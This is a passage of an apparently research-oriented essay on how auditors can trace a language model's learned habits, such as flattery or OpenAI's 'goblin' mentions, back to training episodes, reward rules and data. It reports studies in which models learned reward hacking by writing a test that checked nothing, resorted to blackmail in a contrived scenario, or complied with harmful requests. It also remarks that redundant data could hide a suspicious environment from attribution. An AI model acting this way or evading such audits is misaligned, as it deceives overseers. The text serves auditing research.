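| Without limit | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a problem if the aim is to pay people for data. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, imagine hospitals that pool patient records to train a shared model. Copying data costs nothing, so a hospital could invent a second hospital, submit the same records again and collect more. They keep the Shapley value but charge each participant an entry fee to offset the gain from adding a copy. Zheng and colleagues give another example, in which a firm that only duplicates the entire dataset receives half of the dataset's value.

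An auditor looking for the source of a disposition has no payments to divide, and for that purpose the last two columns look worse. Once the essay data appear ten times, the Banzhaf total for essay feedback is 0.009, while customer service still gets 0.20. An auditor who followed these totals would pick the weaker source because the stronger one was so abundant. A measure that falls to zero with abundance is of little use when many episodes reward the same disposition. The Shapley total for essay feedback stays close to what essay feedback can do by itself.

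The Shapley value has its own weaknesses here. Each of the ten copies gets only 0.057, so an auditor who looks at items one by one without adding them up could still overlook the source. The extra credit for essay feedback also lowers the value of customer service from 0.35 to 0.23, although the customer-service data are unchanged and would have the same effect alone. Someone who wanted to hide a suspicious environment could lower its share by adding a lot of other data that teach the same disposition.

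Han and colleagues' theorem applies only loosely to training runs. Repeating an episode usually adds something, because it updates the model again. Returns don't always diminish either. In the sigmoid example, each episode up to p = 0.5 adds more than the one before it. The theorem fits best when a disposition is near saturation.

### Episodes that exist because of earlier ones

The Shapley formula requires a value of B(S) for every set of episodes, including the set that contains only the 2,000th. In ordinary supervised training, it would be strange but possible to train on the 2,000th example alone, because the examples exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the 2,000th rollout might not exist without the 1,999 episodes before it.

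We could use the logged text anyway, as replay does. In the sigmoid example, each of the roughly 1,082 flattering answers in the log then gets 0.98/1,082, or about 0.0009, of the credit, whether it came first or last, and the other answers get none. This divides the credit consistently, but most of the sets it averages over are impossible histories, in which a learner that hardly ever flatters is given a thousand flattering answers.

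Alternatively, we could let each altered learner generate its own episodes. The players are then turns to practice rather than episodes in the ordinary sense, and the value of the 2,000th turn averages over everything that might have happened in it. All turns in the sigmoid example are equal, so each gets 0.00045. An auditor who has found a particular rollout with a bad sonnet in it would learn nothing about that rollout from this value.

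Asymmetric Shapley values avoid the impossible histories. Zheng and colleagues sort the data into classes with a fixed order and average only over the orders in which every earlier class comes before every later one. They propose this for data that arrive in a stream, with one class for each period. The values within a class then add up to

B(all classes up to and including this one) − B(all earlier classes)

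They don't discuss reinforcement learning, but the idea fits it well if we treat each training round as a class. All the rollouts in a round come from the same model, so leaving some out doesn't change the others. Every set the formula uses therefore consists of the actual training history up to some round, plus part of the batch the model generated next.

With one episode per round, the only order left is the actual one, so each episode's value is how much the probability rose when the learner trained on it. In the sigmoid example, that is 0.00625 in the middle of the run and 0.00001 at either end, the same as credit along the run. The gradient-based scores are therefore approximately Shapley values if we accept that the order of training is fixed.

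Fixing the order gives sensible results in cases of preemption. If essay feedback made the model a flatterer before the customer-service tasks began, the essay rounds get nearly all of the credit and the customer-service rounds almost none, which agrees with the verdict on Suzy and Billy. It works badly for votes. If officials count 70 votes one after another and the candidate needs 51, the 51st vote gets all the credit. Similarly, if we define a disposition by a threshold, such as flattering more than half the time, the round that crosses the threshold would get all the credit. An auditor who uses ordered credit should therefore measure the disposition as a probability, but even then the early episodes get little credit for making the later ones possible.

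### The cost of computing shares

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the result of training on every possible set of episodes. For the sigmoid run's 2,164 episodes, the number of sets has 652 digits. In practice, people sample random orderings of the episodes and average each episode's contribution, but the average converges slowly when contributions vary a lot.

In the sigmoid example we can calculate how slowly. An average episode contributes between 0.00001 and 0.00625, depending on how many others came before it, and the standard deviation is about 2.5 times the average. To estimate one episode's value with a standard error of 10%, we would need around 650 random orders, each with one training run that includes the episode and one that doesn't. Doing this for every episode would take about 1.4 million runs, even though each run can be used for two neighboring episodes in an order.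 This assumes that training on the same set always gives the same result, which it didn't in Nautiyal's three runs.

Wang and colleagues raise a further objection to Shapley values that rely on retraining. These values average over many retrained models, so they measure what an episode tends to contribute under a training method. An episode that mattered in the run being audited may not matter on average.

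In-Run Data Shapley was designed to address both problems. On GPT-2, the simpler version took barely longer than ordinary training, and its approximation of each step's effect was typically off by less than 10%. A more precise version, which takes about twice as long as ordinary training, adds a term for the interaction between examples. If a batch contains many near-copies of an example, this term lowers the example's value and spreads the credit among the copies. The term only covers examples in the same batch, so it doesn't account for the model having already learned the same thing from an earlier batch.

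The method's fast computation also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend directly to Adam. Wang and colleagues used the plain version as a stand-in for Adam and report that this worked well enough in their experiments.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) emphasizes that the validation data must be available before training begins, which is a more awkward limit for auditors. For a disposition, this data would be the prompts that measure it. A company that first hears about the goblins from its users has no such prompts during training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving intermediate copies of the model and using them to approximate the scores later. For reinforcement learning, the company would also have to keep the rollouts and their rewards, since nobody can generate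 the same ones from the finished model.

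## The view that the cause is the group of episodes or the reward rule

The fourth view keeps the but-for test but applies it to the whole group of episodes, or to the reward rule, instead of to a single episode. If none of the 5,000 flattery-rewarding episodes had taught the model anything, it wouldn't flatter its users, so the group passes the test even though no single episode does. Similarly, the house would still be standing if neither fire had started, so the two fires together are a but-for cause of its destruction.

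A reward rule passes the test more simply. Suppose all 5,000 episodes rewarded flattery because one grader scored warm answers above blunt ones. Changing that one preference would change the rewards in all 5,000 episodes. The preference is a bit like the gang leader's order that made everybody fire. An auditor who can name the rule doesn't have to work out what each episode contributed, and the company learns what to fix.

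Removing the episodes and changing the reward rule are different experiments, though. Removing the episodes also removes whatever else they taught the model, such as how to comment on a poem. If we change the rule instead, the model still learns about poems from the same tasks but is no longer rewarded for warmth. In the sigmoid example, both changes have the same effect because the learner has nothing else to learn.

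### Why the scores don't add up

Group removal means deleting a whole set of episodes, an environment or a reward component, and training again. For a set of episodes G, the effect is

effect of G = B(model trained on all episodes) − B(model trained without the updates from G)

With one episode in G, this is leave-one-out influence. It would be convenient if the effect of a larger group were the sum of its members' scores. To see why it usually isn't, take a group of two and remove them in turn:

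effect of {1, 2} = [B(all) − B(all but 1)] + [B(all but 1) − B(all but 1 and 2)]

The first bracket is the leave-one-out score of episode 1. The second is the effect of removing episode 2 from a run that already lacks episode 1, whereas the leave-one-out score of episode 2 is measured with episode 1 still present. The sum of the leave-one-out scores is smaller than the effect of removing the whole group if each removal makes the next one matter more, and larger if each removal makes the next one matter less.

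For the sigmoid learner, the sum of the episodes' scores can be too low or too high. After the full run of 2,164 episodes, removing a random half under recollection lowers the probability of flattery by 0.49, but the scores of the removed episodes add up to only 0.011. Removing the first episode lowers the probability by 0.00001, while removing one more after half are gone lowers it by 0.00625. In the run that stops halfway, the scores add up to nearly 14 times the increase in probability that training produced.

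### Which way the sum errs

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured the error in ordinary supervised training in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models, which are simple classifiers with one weight per feature, on five datasets that included spam, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They made most of the groups coherent, for instance by choosing examples that had similar features or that all strongly affected the same test case. They then retrained without each group and compared the result with the prediction from influence functions, which for a single test case is the sum of the members' scores.

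The sums ranked the groups very well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually underestimated the effects, sometimes by a lot. For a group that consists of m copies of one example, Koh and colleagues derived a formula that shows why:

effect of removing m copies ≈ (sum of their scores) / (1 − m·c)

Here c is roughly the share that one copy contributes to what the model has learned from all examples pointing in that direction. If each copy contributes 1%, removing 50 copies has twice the effect that the sum predicts, and removing 90 has ten times the predicted effect. The sum is least accurate when few similar examples remain to make up for those removed, as happens when an auditor removes every episode that taught a disposition.

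*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from an apparently opposite finding. Two near-duplicate examples can each look valuable, but adding both helps hardly more than adding one, so the sum of their individual values overestimates their joint effect.

The two findings are compatible because one is about removing examples and the other is about adding them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first of two similar batches of episodes raises the rate of flattery by 0.4 and the second raises it by another 0.1, for a joint effect of 0.5. Training on either batch alone would raise the rate by 0.4, so adding the two individual effects gives 0.8, which overestimates the joint effect. After training on both, removing either batch would lower the rate by only 0.1, so the sum is 0.2, which underestimates it.

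Heo and colleagues correct the sum by adding a term for pairs of examples:

predicted change in loss after removing S = (sum of scores) + (1/2N²) · Σ κ(a, b)

N is the number of training examples, and the second sum runs over all pairs in S, including each example paired with itself. κ(a, b) is usually positive if a and b push the model in similar directions and negative if they push it in opposite ones. When we add examples instead of removing them, the scores change sign but the pair term doesn't. So for a group of similar examples, the pair term normally raises the predicted loss whether we add or remove them, and the direction of the error depends on whether the group was raising or lowering the loss.

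| Change to the training data | Prediction from the sum | Effect of the pair term | Error of the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove helpful examples | Loss rises | Larger rise | Underestimate |
| Remove harmful examples | Loss falls | Smaller fall | Overestimate |
| Add helpful examples | Loss falls | Smaller fall | Overestimate |
| Add harmful examples | Loss rises | Larger rise | Underestimate |

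Koh and colleagues found an exception that fits the second row. When removing a group lowered the test loss, their sums did not reliably underestimate the effect. We can apply the table to a disposition by replacing the loss with the rate of blunt answers. Removing episodes that reward flattery raises that rate, so this removal belongs in the first row, at least once the model flatters more than half the time.

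To test the correction, Heo and colleagues retrained models without groups of very similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model. The models ranged from logistic regression to a small image network. The corrected estimate ranked the groups better than the plain sum in all six combinations, and in one case raised the rank correlation by 0.67. On the harder combinations the plain sum did little better than chance, so the excellent rankings from 2019 don't seem to hold for every neural network.

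The correction also helped in choosing 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from picking at random. Picking with the pair term gave 66.9.

For a heavily redundant disposition, I doubt that a pair term is enough. It accounts for the curvature of the quantity we measure, but not for the way that removing data changes the training problem itself. If the measured quantity has no curvature, the pair term is zero, and yet the formula for copies implies that the plain sum is still too small. A correction of the same kind in the sigmoid example gives these results:

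| Share of episodes removed | Plain sum | With a pair term | Actual drop under recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0021 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.49 |

Both estimates use only the learner's response to small changes at the end of training, when it hardly responds at all. The auditor has to remove a thousand episodes and retrain the learner to find out what happens without them.

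### How OpenAI looked for the source of the goblins

OpenAI found a likely source of its models' frequent goblin references without scoring any episodes. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

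The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. Many came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its average response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without the setting. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had just picked up an internet fashion.

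The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. The company therefore took answers its models had given during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to favor answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

A policy-gradient update depends on whether an answer scored better than the alternatives for the same prompt, so this comparison shows which way the reward pushed across many episodes, even if the habit has saturated and every episode has a leave-one-out influence near zero. But it doesn't measure how far the reward moved the model.

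It also left a third of the goblins unexplained, because they appeared in responses without the Nerdy setting. Besides the parallel rise in training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI pointed to a feedback loop. The reward makes the words more common in rollouts, the company reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the words by imitation. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

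OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality but had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

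The account is plausible, but the causal claim is an inference. OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training, and it reports no controlled retraining with and without the reward. Some other reward or dataset that encouraged whimsical language everywhere could also have made the two curves rise together. The fall in March doesn't establish the cause either, because retiring the personality removed the prompt that produced the most goblin mentions but didn't change the model's training. The rise in GPT-5.5 could have come from the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

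The fix doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it changed both the reward and the data, and the company gives no figures for a model trained afterward. A proper test would train the same model several times with the reward and several times without it, then compare how often goblins appear in the outputs.

### Whether a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Judging by a follow-up on much smaller models, the spread seems possible but far from automatic. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to say "goblin" under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and tested them under others. They measured how narrow the habit was by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

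When Llama-3.1-8B learned the habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a gap of 9.6 points. When it learned the habit under "Playful Mentor", the prompt that sounds closest to Nerdy, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit mostly stayed under that prompt.

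Earlier training could change this. When the models first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt and then had the same training under another prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the habit outside the second prompt. But teaching the goblin habit first also narrowed the gap for sycophancy, which the models hadn't yet learned, from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to a default persona that the model's other personas share, so training that changes the default affects all of them.

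They also ran one reinforcement learning experiment in which a model could earn full reward on coding problems by writing a test that checked nothing. The model learned to cheat under a prompt about being a programmer. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

The transfer that OpenAI inferred can therefore happen. But for a playful prompt in particular, the fine-tuning results make me suspect that the reused rollouts mattered a good deal, since training on them could have directly taught the model to mention goblins outside the Nerdy setting. If so, the group of episodes that earned the Nerdy reward is only part of the cause.

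### Who draws the group

Before removing a group of episodes, someone has to decide which episodes belong in it. The but-for test doesn't determine which episodes to include, because too many groups pass it. The 5,000 flattery episodes pass, as do the same episodes plus every arithmetic exercise, and the whole of reinforcement learning.

Halpern's modified definition requires that a cause include nothing superfluous, which reduces the group to 2,001 episodes. But any 2,001 of the 5,000 episodes satisfy the definition, there is no reason to prefer one such group over another, and the number of possible groups has about 1,460 digits.

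Naming the reward rule as the cause avoids this difficulty, because a rule is a single factor that existed before anyone began to investigate. The same is true of environments and datasets, which a company already stores and switches on or off as units.

We still have to choose how broadly to describe the rule. If OpenAI's account is right, the goblins wouldn't have spread if any one of three things had been missing: the preference for creature words, the Nerdy reward as a whole, or the decision to offer personalities. A sensible policy is to name as the cause the narrowest factor whose removal would eliminate the habit and leave the model's other behavior alone. That points to the preference for creature words, since the company presumably wanted the rest of the playful style.

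Sometimes there is no such rule. If hundreds of human raters each liked warm answers a little, for their own reasons, the auditor has to search the episodes to assemble the group, and an incomplete search can be badly misleading. For instance, an auditor who found and removed only a quarter of the sigmoid learner's episodes would see almost no change.

### Large groups

Deleting any large enough group of episodes will have an effect. Deleting all of a model's training deletes all of its habits, so an effect on its own is weak evidence that the auditor has found the right group.

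The usual remedy is to remove a random group of the same size and compare, as Nautiyal did with the rollouts that had earned a bonus. Measuring unrelated abilities also helps. If the model stops flattering but can no longer write code, the group was probably too broad.

How much a group's size affects its influence varies from case to case. Koh and colleagues looked at a dataset of medical sentences that simple rules, instead of people, had labeled. The rules that labeled more sentences had more influence on the trained model, but the more accurate rules didn't. In another dataset, where paid workers had written the examples, the number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence.

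Changing a reward rule largely avoids the problem, because the model still trains on the same number of episodes.

### Groups that replace each other

Redundancy can return at the level of groups. Suppose that essay feedback and customer service would each have made the model a flatterer. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe such cases with a formula that for two groups comes to

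behavior = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the group is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. With both groups present, removing either one leaves the behavior at 1, so each group has an effect of zero.

The goblin habit may have been overdetermined. If the Nerdy reward and the fine-tuning data could each have kept it going in later models, removing only one of them would have changed little. OpenAI dealt with both, which is the safer choice if the goal is to end the habit.

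A defender of the group view will answer that we should also remove groups in combination. With two groups this takes only three extra training runs: one without the first, one without the second and one without both. With 24 groups there are about 16.8 million combinations to remove.

Heidari and colleagues tried to predict the effects of different combinations of data from a small sample of them. They trained small models from scratch on different selections of 24 groups of data, for a task that required a chain of additions. Several groups taught the same step. Using the results from 1,024 selections, they predicted what would happen if every group that taught one step were missing. A predictor that gave each group a fixed score had an average error of 2.74. Their best predictor, which allowed for groups that replace or complete each other, had an average error of 1.40.

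That is a clear improvement, but training a large language model 1,024 times to explain a verbal habit is still impractical. The auditor instead has to guess which groups could substitute for one another and test those together. This guess is easier with a few dozen environments and reward rules than with thousands of episodes.

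## What experiments that remove training data have found

The flattery example assumed 5,000 episodes where 3,000 would have been enough. Testing whether real dispositions have that much redundancy requires deleting part of a real training set, retraining the model and checking whether the behavior remains. Researchers have done this with several language models, but mostly in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, or in training on pairs of better and worse answers. Those examples exist before training starts, so replay and recollection are the same, and applying the results to reinforcement learning episodes is an inference.

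### Seven habits of an assistant

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits from a model by deleting the documents that seemed to have taught them. They started from OLMo 3 7B before it was trained to act as a chat assistant. To save money, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, 1% of the full set, and trained only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter).

They chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning: bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They wrote 100 test questions for each behavior, and another language model graded the answers.

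Four kinds of method scored the documents. In the first, a language model read each document and judged whether it might encourage the behavior. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of the behavior in the model's internal activations. The third, an activation method, compared how fine-tuning had shifted those activations on a document with how it had shifted them on questions that bring out the behavior. The fourth, EK-FAC, uses gradients to approximate the influence function.

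Rosser and Lee deleted the highest-scoring 10% of documents, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained with the same number of random documents removed. They then repeated the experiment with 25%. They had expected 5% or 10% to be enough, but for every behavior except refusal, targeted deletions were generally no better than random ones. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely become an assistant and scored like the model before fine-tuning on the other behaviors.

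The result for validating feelings is especially odd. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so a 10% deletion was easily large enough to remove them all. Yet the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

Rosser and Lee also studied the habit of presenting both sides by deleting documents in steps, following the language model's ranking. The habit became rarer as they deleted more documents, but it declined just as quickly when they deleted documents at random. We would expect this if the documents were nearly interchangeable, like votes.

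They also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. When they added the 25% of documents that the probe or the language model had flagged for refusal, refusal came back. Deleting the flagged documents had weakened refusal, so both experiments give evidence that these documents contribute to it.

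### A control with a known source

Rosser and Lee tested whether the methods had failed to find the right documents. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 documents to delete.

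The last column below is a calculation of what the rate would have been if every bad document had contributed equally.

| Method | Bad documents deleted | Misaligned answers | Rate if all counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 (50%) | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 (71%) | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| Activations | 4,058 (68%) | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 (76%) | 2.7% | 4.4% |
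| Language model as judge | 5,837 (97%) | 0% | 0.5% |

The random deletion shows some redundancy, since half of the bad documents still produced about three quarters of the misalignment. But the number of bad documents isn't the only thing that matters, since EK-FAC deleted 191 more of them than the activation method did and still left twice as much misalignment.

The most likely reason is that the documents differ in strength and EK-FAC left more of the strong ones in the training data. The methods also deleted different ordinary conversations, some of which may have counteracted the bad advice. Chance is another possibility. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the sampling error is about one percentage point. Retraining with a different random seed could move a rate by more than that, but Rosser and Lee give a single rate for each method, so we can't tell how much.

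The control shows that the methods can find a bad source when it looks different from the rest of the data. Risky financial advice is easy to recognize, but an answer that nudges a model toward presenting both sides may not be. The control also deleted half of the documents, while the main experiment deleted at most a quarter. If the model learned to present both sides from several thousand documents, deleting 2,500 of them might not be enough.

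### Habits that the model may already have had

Rosser and Lee favor a different explanation: fine-tuning elicited most of these habits rather than teaching them. OLMo 3 had already gone through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens of text, which included instructions, reasoning and some of the material that its developers later reused for fine-tuning. By then it could perhaps play an assistant who presents both sides and leans liberal. Almost any fine-tuning data, even coding problems, would then make it play that character more consistently.

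Filtering fails when many fine-tuning documents taught the same habit (redundancy) and when fine-tuning brought out a habit the model had already learned (elicitation). Deleting enough of the documents will remove a redundant habit. If the habit was elicited, no particular fine-tuning document has much to do with it, and an auditor should look at earlier training.

Elicitation is also a problem for the NESS test. If coding problems alone are enough to bring out a habit, then some set of them is sufficient but would not be if any one were removed, and every problem in that set counts as a cause. A sorting exercise could then count as a cause of the model's evenhandedness about politics. The arithmetic exercises in the flattery example failed the test only because they had no effect on flattery.

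One way to separate the explanations is to look for the habit before fine-tuning. This is difficult because the model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 49% for Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model and 98% for the published version of OLMo 3. When Rosser and Lee started the earlier model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, it looked more like the fine-tuned model. The difference disappeared for some habits, but a reasonably large gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

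They also took answers from the published model, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had both that model and the one without fine-tuning continue them. For most habits, the two models continued in much the same way. Refusal and validating feelings again looked as if fine-tuning had taught them. Filtering didn't remove validating feelings, so that habit is the best candidate for real redundancy among the seven.

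To test a model without the earlier exposure, Rosser and Lee repeated two of the deletion experiments on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Deleting documents worked somewhat better on this version, especially when they deleted 10% in the experiment on validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. This suggests that mid-training explains part of the original failure.

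The evidence about bold text is less clear. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training documents, and the retrained model used bold as often as before. A reader who tried to replicate this with an AI model's help reported that the original test had changed only the coding data, and that removing bold from the right documents did reduce its use. The reader also found bold text in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, whereas the original figure was 29%. Fine-tuning would then account for less of the bold text, which fits elicitation, but the replication was quick and may have used different questions.

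### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) tests whether a habit comes from the training answers by having another model write them. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash, before any other fine-tuning, on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data.

The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro picked up two of Gemini's traits. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither trait persisted when the training used OLMo 3's original answers, which came from other companies' models. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the answers made the difference. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when users keep saying that an answer is wrong, hardly depended on which models had written the answers.

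The researchers then changed only part of the data. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. When they replaced only Gemini's answers to those prompts, the confusion about dates went away, but when they deleted the prompts, almost nothing changed. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

As in the life-preserver problem, the result depends on what takes the place of the thing removed. After a deletion, nothing in the data shows the model how to handle dates, so the remaining Gemini answers influence how it does so, whereas after a replacement, 734 answers show it a different way to handle them. The effect of a replacement therefore combines losing the old answers with gaining the new ones, so it probably overstates what the old answers contributed. It does show that the starting model didn't make the trait inevitable, which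 a failed deletion can't show.

Google DeepMind doesn't know how the other answers make up for the removed ones. The model may infer what sort of character would have written them, or milder examples of the trait may remain in the data. Many different groups of answers each seem to be enough to raise the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised it. By contrast, the 163 bad documents that remained in Rosser and Lee's control had no measurable effect, so the number of examples needed to produce a disposition varies a lot.

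### A harmful behavior that filtering reduced

Filtering worked much better in Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which studied OLMo 2 7B after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the accepted answer to the rejected one. The model almost always refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterward it sometimes complied if the request came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

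The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts, and 7.63% of the answers were harmful. They then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how strongly each seemed to encourage this behavior, deleted the top pairs and repeated the whole DPO stage. They used three ranking methods: a probe, gradients, and a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The first two resemble the methods of Rosser and Lee.

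| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Deleting 3,000 pairs chosen by toxicity ratings, 0.8% of the data, cut the behavior by more than half. The largest cut from deleting pairs this way was 63%, using the probe and 30,000 deletions. After random deletions, the rate of the behavior ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%. That spread is wider than the stated margins of about half a point would suggest, because those margins reflect only the choice of test prompts. A one-point difference between two methods is therefore little evidence that one works better.

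They also tried switching the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the answer it had previously learned to avoid. Switching 30,000 pairs picked by the probe lowered the harmful rate to 1.66%. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered it to 4.96%, so part of the drop didn't depend on which pairs were switched. With only 3,000 pairs picked by the probe, switching gave a harmful rate of 6.38%, which was worse than deleting.

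Deleting whole sources produced the largest reduction. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted every pair from the four models most implicated by their best ranking, the rate fell to 1.17%, and the score on a set of grade-school math problems didn't drop.

Three facts help explain why filtering worked here but not for most of Rosser and Lee's habits. The behavior was almost absent before DPO, so this stage had introduced it. It was also far from saturated, at under 8%. And the data contained both pairs that taught the behavior and pairs that taught against it. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a summary of the same work, the accepted answer in the top-ranked pairs complied with a request, for instance to mock a public figure's appearance in a poem, and the rejected answer refused. In the bottom-ranked pairs, the reverse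 was true.

My guess is that this opposition matters most. If thousands of pairs pushed the model toward complying and thousands pushed it toward refusing, deleting a small share from one side could shift the balance. No one has reported fine-tuning data written to discourage an assistant from presenting both sides, so that habit may have had no such opposition.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

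The clearest evidence of redundancy in reinforcement learning comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, on one algebra problem about the wind pressure on a sail. The best saved model scored 74.0% on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, up from 36.0% before training. A model trained on 1,209 problems, including this one, scored 75.2%.

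Training on a single problem still involves many episodes. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 episodes. The best model for the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million episodes. The experiment shows that different tasks can substitute for one another, but it doesn't measure what one episode contributes.

Wang and colleagues list results for training on each of 14 problems alone. When they picked the best saved model in each case, 12 of the problems raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the full set. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard, but they still raised the score by 18 and 9 points respectively.

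Whole tasks, unlike single updates, can closely resemble the two fires, because each is nearly enough by itself to produce the improvement. Wang and colleagues didn't retrain on the full set with one problem missing, but it seems safe to infer that this would have changed almost nothing, even if the missing problem were the sail problem, which can produce nearly the whole improvement alone.

The subject of a problem was also a poor predictor of which skills improved after training on it. Training on a geometry problem improved algebra, and one number theory problem improved number theory less than a precalculus problem did. An auditor who looks for the source of a skill only among tasks on the same subject could miss it.

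### Removing the reward

Wang and colleagues also trained on the sail problem with parts of the training objective missing. The two relevant parts are the policy-gradient term, which makes rewarded answers more likely, and the entropy term, which encourages varied answers, whether or not they are correct. With the other parts in place, the MATH500 scores were as follows:

| Training objective | Score |
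|---|---|
| Both terms | 74.8% |
| Without the policy-gradient term | 65.4% |
| Without the entropy term | 70.8% |
| Without either | 39.0% |

Removing the policy-gradient term lowers the score by 9.4 points and removing the entropy term lowers it by 4.0, a total of 13.4. Removing both lowers it by 35.8. An auditor who removed one term at a time would conclude that most of the improvement had some other source. The Shapley values are 20.6 points for the policy-gradient term and 15.2 for the entropy term, which add up to the full 35.8. These figures come from the best saved models in a small set of runs, so they could change, but the gap between 13.4 and 35.8 is large.

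The model probably improved so much at mathematics without any reward for correct answers because training elicited an ability it already had. Wang and colleagues think the base model could already reason well, and they found that for some problems much of the gain may have come from fixing the format of its answers. Before training, it answered one test problem by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Almost anything that stops this kind of failure will raise the score. The effect also depends heavily on the model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 2.4 points from the full set and 5.0 from the sail problem.

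The model solved its single training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score on six tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. For a geometry problem, the scores rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. These gains seem to conflict with the account of saturation. Without the entropy term, however, there was little improvement after about step 150, which suggests that the reward itself produced little further learning and fits the account fairly well. Even so, a model's success on its training tasks is not enough reason for an auditor to dismiss late episodes.

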